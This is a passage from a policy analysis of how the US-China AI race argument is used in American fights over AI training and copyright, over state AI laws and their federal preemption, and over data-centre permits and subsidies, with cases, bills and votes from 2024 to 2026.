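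Rights holders objected within days. More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers signed an open letter saying that American leadership in AI must not come at the expense of the creative industries. Some rights holders have used the race argument themselves. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, whose members include content creators, told a court that fair licensing helps maintain US leadership in AI.

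Public Knowledge (2025), a public-interest group outside the industry, also supported the developers' position. It warned that wider copyright protection would restrict all kinds of computational research and even how people read and learn.

### The Copyright Office and the president

The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, received about 10,000 public comments on AI training and released its report on 9 May 2025. It concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. It warned that using huge numbers of works commercially to make content that competes with them could fall outside fair use, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. The office also described a harm called market dilution. For example, a model trained on romance novels might flood the market with new ones and reduce human authors' sales without copying any of their sentences. The office recommended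 letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

The next day the White House dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter. Joe Morelle, a senior Democrat in the House, linked her dismissal to Elon Musk's wish to train AI on copyrighted works. The timing is suspicious, but Trump may have wanted control of the whole library, since he had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, the day before the report came out. Perlmutter sued, and in September an appeals court let her return to work while her case continued.

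Trump made OpenAI's argument on 23 July 2025, at the launch of the AI Action Plan. He said that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every article and book, and added, "China's not doing it." The plan contained no proposal on copyright. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress consider helping rights holders license their works collectively. It also recommended that Congress leave open the question of when a developer needs a licence.

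### The judges' reasons

By then two federal judges in California had ruled on the question, in the same week of June 2025. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found training "transformative—spectacularly so". He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use.

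Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors suing it had almost no evidence that its models harmed their sales. He thought that authors with good evidence of market dilution would often win. He also called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He wrote that if the books were as necessary as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them. Neither judge relied on competition with China.

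Edward Lee (2025), a law professor, told a Senate committee the following month that judges should decide no more than each case requires, citing China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and AI's status as a national priority in the United States. He thought Alsup had gone too far in his remarks on pirated books, and Chhabria in his remarks on market dilution. Lee's use of the race argument is more modest than OpenAI's, since narrow rulings can go against a company as easily as for it.

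Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. It is a poor benchmark for that, because the remaining claim concerned piracy and Alsup had already found the training itself lawful. The law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so Anthropic could have faced about $75 billion in damages at trial. The payment did not cripple the company, which announced $13 billion of new investment in the same week as the settlement. The settlement also meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's ruling on training.

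### An ordinary copyright case

The first appeals court to rule on AI training heard the race argument repeatedly. The case involved Ross Intelligence, a company founded to build a search engine for legal questions, and its competitor Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross's contractor used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments, and Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sued Ross.

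In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left the question of fair use to a jury, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against Ross. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Ross had too little evidence that it was not building a substitute for Westlaw, or that there was no potential market for training data. The writers who sued Meta also lost because they had too little evidence about market effects, so the requirement has hurt both AI developers and copyright holders.

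On appeal, Ross turned to national security, warning in a brief quoted by the legal news service Law360 that the ruling "risks ending the American lead in AI development". Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that the company wrote to the judges in March 2026 about Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Ross said the dispute confirmed that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security.

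The judges were more interested in the headnotes. At the June hearing they asked what Ross had copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original, according to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*. On 29 September Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly. Ross had advertised its prices against Westlaw's, which made the competition hard to deny.

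Supporters of broad fair use criticised the ruling. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, welcomed the ruling, and Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects its reasoning to threaten other developers. The ruling's reach is uncertain because Ross's engine only returned passages from judgments and generated no text. It also does not bind courts in New York, where the largest case is under way.

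### The government joins the New York case

In 2025, OpenAI asked the government to weigh in on lawsuits where important principles were at risk. The U.S. Department of Justice did so on 1 September 2026 in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), urging the court hearing the cases of The New York Times and other rights holders against OpenAI and Microsoft to accept training as fair use. The department wrote that rules that make AI significantly harder to develop "threaten national security" and help foreign adversaries. The filing appears to be the government's first in such a case, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), and the judge, Sidney Stein, is free to ignore it.

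The department makes the national security argument in the opening pages of its statement to explain why the government cares about the case. Its legal argument is mainly about the purpose of training and the market for the works. The department calls the theory of market dilution "deeply flawed" because a new work in the same genre is not a copy, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). The Copyright Office had endorsed that theory a year earlier.

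In a footnote, the department takes no position on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible. The race argument depends heavily on that point, since a cheap and workable licence would reduce the country's lead only slightly. The department maintains only that compulsory payment would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage.

It also argues that licence fees would leave the field to the largest technology companies and amount to "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". Writers who oppose free training see it as a transfer of wealth from them to AI companies, while the department sees licensing as a transfer in the other direction. Both sides assume an answer to the question before the court, which is whether the authors had a right to be paid.

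The government already has a way to obtain copyrighted works for national security. When a company infringes copyright on the government's behalf and with its consent, the owner cannot sue the company and can only claim compensation from the government. The department said it was not claiming such consent for OpenAI's copying. If the government had used this power, taxpayers would have paid for the copying and Congress could have seen the cost, whereas a fair use ruling leaves authors to bear it.

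In the New York case, both sides have had to produce evidence that the other can challenge. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. That is strong evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles word for word, but a reader who gets an accurate summary may still have no need to visit the newspaper's website. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers also object to OpenAI looking up their articles to answer questions. The public can read both sides' briefs only with parts blacked out.

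*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on 10.8 million works at the start of November. Damages normally start at $750 a work, so they could exceed $8 billion, although a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work. The Times sued in December 2023, and OpenAI released several generations of models while the court gathered evidence.

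## The attempt to stop US states from regulating AI

OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in the same March 2025 submission in which it called copyright a matter of national security. It wanted preemption, meaning federal law or action that overrides state laws or stops states from making them. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and state legislatures were writing their own. An investor in OpenAI had already cited the race with China in opposing a California bill.

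### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to companies that spent more than $10 million on further training of such a model. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

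Before training a model of this size, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would have needed an independent audit every year, and it would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve later changes to the size threshold.

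Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, including OpenAI, campaigned against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes the firm's campaign website, stopsb1047.com, which claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. In a letter to Wiener of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", so this was the worst time to burden the industry, and that developers might leave California for other states or countries, including China.

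The claim about China depends on how many weeks the bill would have delayed a developer, and the letter gives no estimate. A company that moves from San Francisco to Austin to escape a Californian law is also no loss to the United States. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the $100 million threshold would not exempt start-ups, since many had raised more than that. But a start-up that raises $100 million seldom spends all of it on training one model. The firm expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year because developers were using about four times as much computing power each year. But computing power was only half of the test. As chips improved, a model could pass 10^26 operations for much less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

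Some of the letter's narrower complaints were better, and legislators acted on several of them that month. Andreessen Horowitz had objected that the rule on further training had no minimum cost, and the final bill set one at $10 million. It had also warned that competitors could get confidential safety reports through public records requests, and the final bill exempted those reports. Legislators also dropped a requirement that developers certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury. Because these objections concerned particular clauses, legislators could address them through ordinary review, but no amendment could have answered the claim about China.

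Many opponents of the bill made arguments that did not depend on competition with China. Fortune (2024) reported that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it, and that critics thought it was vague and focused too much on models instead of their uses. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for California's "innovation economy", according to the AI Now Institute. Anthropic first opposed the bill and later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

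Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict rules to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. The message does not mention China. Newsom rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

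The reasons Newsom gave for the veto resemble the researchers' criticisms much more than the investors' warning about China, and he signed a lighter law exactly a year later. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to immense pressure. Newsom was certainly under pressure, and his stated reasons may not have been his real ones.

### From the Senate hearing to the House bill

On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The four witnesses were the chief executives of OpenAI, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and the president of Microsoft. Cruz opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He warned against European regulation and complained that Joe Biden's approach had inspired state legislatures to threaten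 start-ups with heavy compliance costs. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that the executives urged a hands-off approach. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also said she was "all for winning", but wanted to do so by setting standards.

Cruz offered the early internet as his model, saying that Congress had passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998 so that state laws would not stifle online commerce. The original moratorium in fact lasted three years, although Congress kept extending it. It only stopped states from taxing internet access or singling out online sales for special taxes, so they could still prosecute an online shop for fraud.

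Three days after the hearing, House Republicans published a much broader ban as part of Donald Trump's budget bill. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a ten-year moratorium the year before, according to techyes, a technology news site. DLA Piper, a law firm, quotes the later wording, which barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The ban exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt and general laws that treated AI like anything else. Just before the House vote, Republicans added an exception for criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

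*Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) listed state laws that the moratorium would affect. By Cantwell's account, these included Colorado's ban on software that landlords use to set rents, rights in 17 states to opt out of automated profiling, and Maryland's requirement that state agencies assess high-risk AI before using it. A state could therefore have lost control over some of its own purchases. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and read it broadly, and she acknowledged that some of her examples were uncertain, but most of the laws on her list would not have slowed the training of a frontier model at all.

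### What it means to put a ban in a budget bill

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and in 2025 the Republicans had 53 seats. The Senate limits debate on a budget reconciliation bill to 20 hours, so the bill needs only a simple majority. Reconciliation therefore gave Republicans a way to pass a ban on state AI laws without any Democratic votes.

The Senate's Byrd Rule is meant to prevent this use of the procedure. It keeps out provisions that are "extraneous" to the federal budget, according to Tech Policy Press. A ban on state regulation neither raises nor spends federal money, but House Republicans put it in a section that gave the Commerce Department funds to modernise federal computer systems with AI. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, thought the ban sounded "like a policy change" and was unlikely to survive, MarketBeat reported.

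The package also made it hard to vote on the ban alone. A House member who wanted to vote against the ban would have had to vote against tax cuts, border security and most of the president's programme as well.

The House moved quickly and often at night:

- 14 May: the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban early in the morning, less than three days after its publication. IAPP gives the vote as 29–24, while The Markup (2025) gives 30–24 for the committee's budget bill as a whole, so these were probably two separate votes.
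- 18 May: the Budget Committee, which had rejected the whole package two days earlier, approved it by 17 votes to 16, with four members voting "present". The official record, the House Budget Committee's *On Favorably Reporting the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to the House* (2025), puts the vote at 10:37 p.m. on a Sunday.
- 21 May: Republican leaders called up the rules for the final debate at 11:50 p.m., according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). The rules waived all procedural objections to the bill.
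- 22 May: the House passed it early in the morning by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present". The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025) lists the vote under the previous day because the sitting had run through the night.

A House subcommittee did hold a hearing on AI regulation, but on 21 May, a week after the full committee had approved the ban.

At least one member who voted for the bill had not noticed the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, wrote in early June, "Full transparency, I did not know about this section," according to an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. MeriTalk quotes her as saying she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security. She said she would have voted no had she known, in which case the bill would have failed by 214 votes to 215.

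The ban was public throughout. Democrats tried to remove it in committee, and journalists covered it from the first week. It still fits part of the critics' charge, because the House came close to overriding dozens of state laws without a separate floor vote on the subject. *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson considered the provision vital for national security, and if he was right, that was a strong reason to debate it openly.

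### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Cruz rewrote the provision in June to get it past the Byrd Rule. According to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, the House version would have banned enforcement directly, while the Senate version would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the condition applied to $500 million of new broadband money. Tying the ban to a payment made it look like a budget matter, and the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, eventually let it stand.

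Republicans defeated the proposed ban on state AI regulation. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed Senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among its fiercest opponents. Most Republican governors signed a letter against it, according to PBS, and parents whose children had died after online harms also asked senators to remove it. In a statement printed by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025), Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, recognised the risks of overregulation and of "competition from China". But he thought the ban was too great a danger to state laws such as the ELVIS Act, which protects singers' voices from AI imitation.

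Cruz answered with the race argument, saying that any Republican who voted to remove the ban was voting to give "a massive gift to communist China", as quoted by The Daily BS (2025), a conservative news site. He was asking his colleagues to make what Gilad Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, but he didn't persuade enough of them.

On the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the agreement on Monday night. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (The New York Times, quoted in R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote*). She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to strike the whole section.

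The Senate Press Gallery's official log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), shows that Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m. and voting began at 4:09. At 4:24 the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against it. Bill Sponsor's legislative record, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), gives the same count.

The vote margin exaggerates how unpopular the ban was. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the amended version had momentum until Blackburn left the deal. Once the provision was lost, its supporters had little reason to defend it on the record, and even Cruz voted to remove it. When he conceded defeat, he said how pleased China would be. Blackburn pointed out that Congress had passed no laws on children's safety or copyright in AI, and MarketBeat quotes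 her as adding, "But you know who has passed it? The states."

### The case for one national rule

Some good arguments for national AI rules have nothing to do with China. One is that a company may face conflicting duties in different states. McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* warns that overlapping state requirements will make it hard to comply efficiently across the country. Overlapping rules are a nuisance, but they don't always conflict. If one state requires a report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. A conflict would arise if one state required hiring software to correct for different results between racial groups and another prohibited the correction. The company would then need two versions of its product or have to leave one of the states.

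Compliance costs are a stronger argument, especially for small firms. Suppose following one state's rules on hiring software costs $30,000 a year in legal work and testing. In 20 states with different rules, that comes to $600,000, regardless of how many customers the company has. A start-up with $2 million in revenue might have to close, while Microsoft could easily afford it, so differing state laws could protect the largest firms from competition. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, had worried about the burden of his state's AI law when he signed it, and he supported the moratorium.

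The third argument is that one state's AI law affects people in other states. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone. People in Ohio then live with a law passed by California legislators they can't vote out. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution leaves interstate commerce to the federal government. But a permissive state's law can also affect people elsewhere, since criminals could use a model trained there to attack hospitals in any other state.

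Some supporters overstated how many rules already existed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute spoke of "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up". Reason, a libertarian magazine, counted nearly 100 state laws in force and nearly 1,000 proposals, most of which will probably fail. The Markup cites a count of almost 600 draft bills in 45 states by May 2025. A small firm does not have to comply with proposals, but their number is still a fair measure of how uncertain the future looks to it.

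### Preemption with and without a federal standard

All three arguments support replacing many state rules with a single federal one. The 2025 ban would have blocked the state rules without setting any federal safety test, reporting duty or disclosure rule for AI developers, although Brett Guthrie, the House committee chairman who introduced it, justified it as a way to fix the patchwork of state laws.

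Congress has at least three options:

- A federal floor: every company must meet a national minimum, and states may ask for more, as they do with the minimum wage. This protects people everywhere but leaves the patchwork in place.
- A federal ceiling: a national rule replaces state rules on the same subject. This ends the patchwork, and how well it protects people depends on how strict the national rule is.
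- A bare moratorium: states must stop, and no national rule takes over.

Defenders of a moratorium say it gives Congress time to write a good law before the states settle the matter. But it would also remove much of the pressure to write one. A company that faces 20 state laws has a reason to ask Congress for a single standard, even a fairly demanding one. If Congress has already suspended those laws for ten years, the same company does best when Congress does nothing, and its lobbyists only have to block new bills.

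Later proposals tried harder to offer something in exchange. The U.S. Congress' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which a Republican representative introduced in September 2025, combines a temporary moratorium with a national framework and a federal action plan. However, the action plan is for the government and is not a duty on developers. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) records the bill's referral to a dozen committees in December 2025 as the latest step.

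### The December 2025 order

In November 2025, Trump himself wrote on social media that the country needed one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes, and that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but gave up in early December after objections from both parties.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It describes the United States as being in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and it gives federal agencies several tasks:

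- Litigation: the attorney general was to create a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- A list of targets: the Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Funding: states with such laws would become ineligible for money left over from the federal broadband programme, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on their other grants.
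- Federal rules: the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI developers alter truthful outputs.

The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft was to leave some state powers in place, including those over child safety and the states' own purchases of AI.

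A president can't repeal a state law, so the order threatens states with lawsuits and lost money. The money may matter more. It comes from the broadband programme, which started with $42 billion and had roughly half left after the states had planned their networks. Five months before the order, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a provision that used the programme's money in the same way. The courts generally hold that only Congress can attach new conditions to the money it grants, so a state that lost funds would have a good case. But a governor who is counting on the money may drop a bill rather than spend three years in court.

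The order received the least public scrutiny of the attempts at preemption. The House and the Senate had voted on preemption, but the order needed no hearing, comment period or vote. A leaked draft had, however, given opponents three weeks' warning.

### Congress and the courts in 2026

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. Its most likely constitutional argument was that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. Andreessen Horowitz had made the same argument against SB 1047, citing separate opinions from a Supreme Court case about pork. But the Court's ruling in that case let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs. Under that ruling, California could probably also set conditions for AI models sold to Californians.

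The first big test came in Colorado, whose 2024 law required reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump's order had criticised that law by name. Musk's xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law itself led to unequal treatment. In May, before a judge had decided the main questions, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. Colorado's politicians had been trying to soften the law since 2024 and had postponed it, so the lawsuit probably sped up a change that was already under way.

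xAI had less success in California. It asked a federal judge to suspend a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and in March the judge refused.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI rules that impose undue burdens. The administration wanted to keep states from regulating AI development at all, because of its implications for foreign policy and national security, but it did not want a new federal AI regulator. Senator Blackburn, who had defeated an earlier attempt at preemption that set no federal standard, published her own draft the same month. It would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models and, in exchange, made AI developers legally responsible for taking care to prevent foreseeable harm. Congress had passed neither proposal by the November elections.

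### The laws that passed anyway

Three large states adopted laws on frontier models while the federal government was trying to discourage such laws. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the laws' main terms.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
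|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

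Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 is much less strict than SB 1047. It does not require a shutdown mechanism or an outside audit, and it doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. Developers mainly have to publish their safety plans and follow them. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted a warning that early measures based on little evidence might prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities.

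New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it close to California's law, and signed it about a week after Trump's order. Illinois then added the audits that California had dropped. The states copied much from one another, which makes the patchwork less chaotic than its critics feared, at least for frontier models. The California and New York laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the argument about small firms hardly applies to them. It applies much better to laws like Colorado's, which covered ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions.

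Stopsb1047.com had predicted that regulation in California would give China the lead in AI. By the autumn of 2026, SB 53 had been in force for most of a year, and the United States was still ahead. That is only weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have required more, but it is stronger evidence against the claim that any state law on frontier AI endangers the American lead.

### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

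After failing to get preemption through Congress, parts of the industry tried to influence who was elected to it. In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reported in May 2026 that the group had raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

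Meta, which already paid for the American Edge Project's advertisements about China, created two super PACs of its own, one for California and one for other state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had committed $65 million. State elections matter to a company that wants fewer state laws, and they are much cheaper to influence than races for Congress.

People who wanted stricter rules organised as well. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up the Public First network to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The donation suggests that the industry was not united against regulation, though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in rules it could meet more easily than its competitors. Even with that donation, the safety groups started with far less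 money than Leading the Future and Meta.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Some of the group's advertisements attacked him over the work that Palantir, his former employer, did for the immigration authorities, which was unpopular with Democratic primary voters in Manhattan. The group's statement of purpose emphasized China, but its strategists evidently thought that immigration enforcement would win more votes.

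In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, especially on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but it did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

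It is hard to tell from results like these whether the money worked. Campaign groups often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, so the safety groups could have won without changing any votes. In a wave election, the side that backed more members of the winning party also looks effective, even if the industry groups changed thousands of votes and still lost. The results do show that the industry spent more than $150 million without getting a Congress that would readily override the states. According to Transformer, strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, although any such law would still need Trump's signature.

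## Data centres: permits, electricity and public subsidy

Electricity bills, a campaign issue in 2026, depend heavily on state utility commissions, which few voters watch. A large AI data centre houses tens of thousands of chips that run day and night, and the biggest ones planned need more power than most American cities. They also need hundreds of acres of land, new high-voltage lines and cooling. Evaporative cooling can use millions of gallons of water a day. Closed-loop liquid cooling uses far less water but usually more electricity.

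Several public bodies share the decision, and the federal government often has the smallest part in it.

| What the developer needs | Who normally decides |
|---|---|
| Land and building permits | The city or county (in Louisiana, the parish) |
| New power plants, and the rates that pay for them | The state utility commission, in states where utilities own their plants |
| A connection to the grid | The utility and the regional grid operator, under federal rules |
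| Permits for air pollution and waste water | Usually a state agency, under federal law |
| Use of wetlands or federal land | Federal agencies |
| Tax relief | The state legislature and local governments |

### The federal permit order

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, Donald Trump signed an order on data centre permits. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers AI data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. Trump gave federal agencies these main instructions:

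- Environmental review: the National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study a project's effects before they approve or fund it. Agencies are to exempt more data centre work from these studies. They are also to presume that aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger one, so a $10 billion data centre could in principle get $4.9 billion in federal loans without a study.
- Wildlife and wetlands: officials are to assess ten years of typical construction on federal sites together, instead of project by project, and the Army is to consider a standard permit for building in wetlands and rivers.
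- Land: the Interior and Energy departments are to offer sites, and the Defense Department may lease out land on military bases.
- Money: the Commerce Department is to arrange support such as loans, grants and tax incentives.

Trump wrote, without naming China, that he wanted to "vault the United States further into the lead" in critical technologies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) went further, promising "global dominance in AI", and said that long and complex regulations hold the country back. Joe Biden had also invoked American leadership when he signed an order on AI data centres in January 2025. Trump revoked that order, which the White House criticised for its climate and diversity requirements.

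The new executive order changes less than it seems to. A data centre on private land may need hardly any federal approval, and a president can't tell a state commission what electricity rates to set. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, points out that many of the changes require agencies to rewrite regulations, which is slow and likely to end in court. Agencies have carried out some of the order. The Energy Department quickly named four of its own sites for data centres, and in January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers extended one of its standard wetland permits to cover data centres.

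### Meta comes to Richland Parish

Richland Parish is a poor farming area in north-east Louisiana. In December 2024 Meta announced a $10 billion data centre there, which it later named Hyperion. State officials had negotiated under the code name Project Sucre, with non-disclosure agreements to keep the company's identity secret.

Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements. Companies have an ordinary reason to want secrecy, since landowners raise their prices when they learn who is buying. But residents can't object to a plan they haven't heard of, and they may learn about an official's private interest only after the deal. *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center* (Hazelwood, 2026) reports that Jay Morris, a state senator who helped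 bring the project to the parish, sold land beside it.

Louisiana had prepared the tax terms before most people knew about Meta's project. Act 730, a state law of June 2024, refunds state and local sales tax on data centre equipment if the owner invests at least $200 million and creates at least 50 jobs. The state also expected Meta to use a programme that reimburses companies for part of their payroll.

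Sales tax relief is worth a lot to a data centre because chips are expensive and wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta bought $20 billion of equipment and the combined sales tax was 10 per cent. The relief would be worth $2 billion, or $4 million for each of the 500 jobs Meta has promised. Without the relief, Louisiana might still not have collected that money, because more than 30 states offer data centres similar relief and Meta could have gone to one of them. The region still collects tax on other spending. Rob Cleveland, who runs the region's economic development organisation, cited a study the organisation had commissioned that predicted $160 million in sales tax over five years and $1 billion in construction wages. He also welcomed rising rents because he expected them to attract housebuilders, although tenants would have to pay more.

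### Ten months at the utility commission

Entergy Louisiana, the local electricity monopoly, applied on 30 October 2024 to build three gas power plants for "a single customer", in the words of the case title. The plants would produce 2,262 megawatts and cost about $3.2 billion. Two would be near the data centre and start up in late 2028, according to the American Public Power Association, and the third would be at an existing power station near New Orleans. S&P Global put Entergy's total investment, including the transmission lines, at about $5 billion.

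The Louisiana Public Service Commission, whose five members are elected, had to approve the plants. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) reports that other parties to the case sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information, and that 21 witnesses gave evidence in writing or at a three-day hearing in July 2025. Entergy reached a settlement with the commission's staff on 2 July. Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association joined it on 11 July, after winning further conditions.

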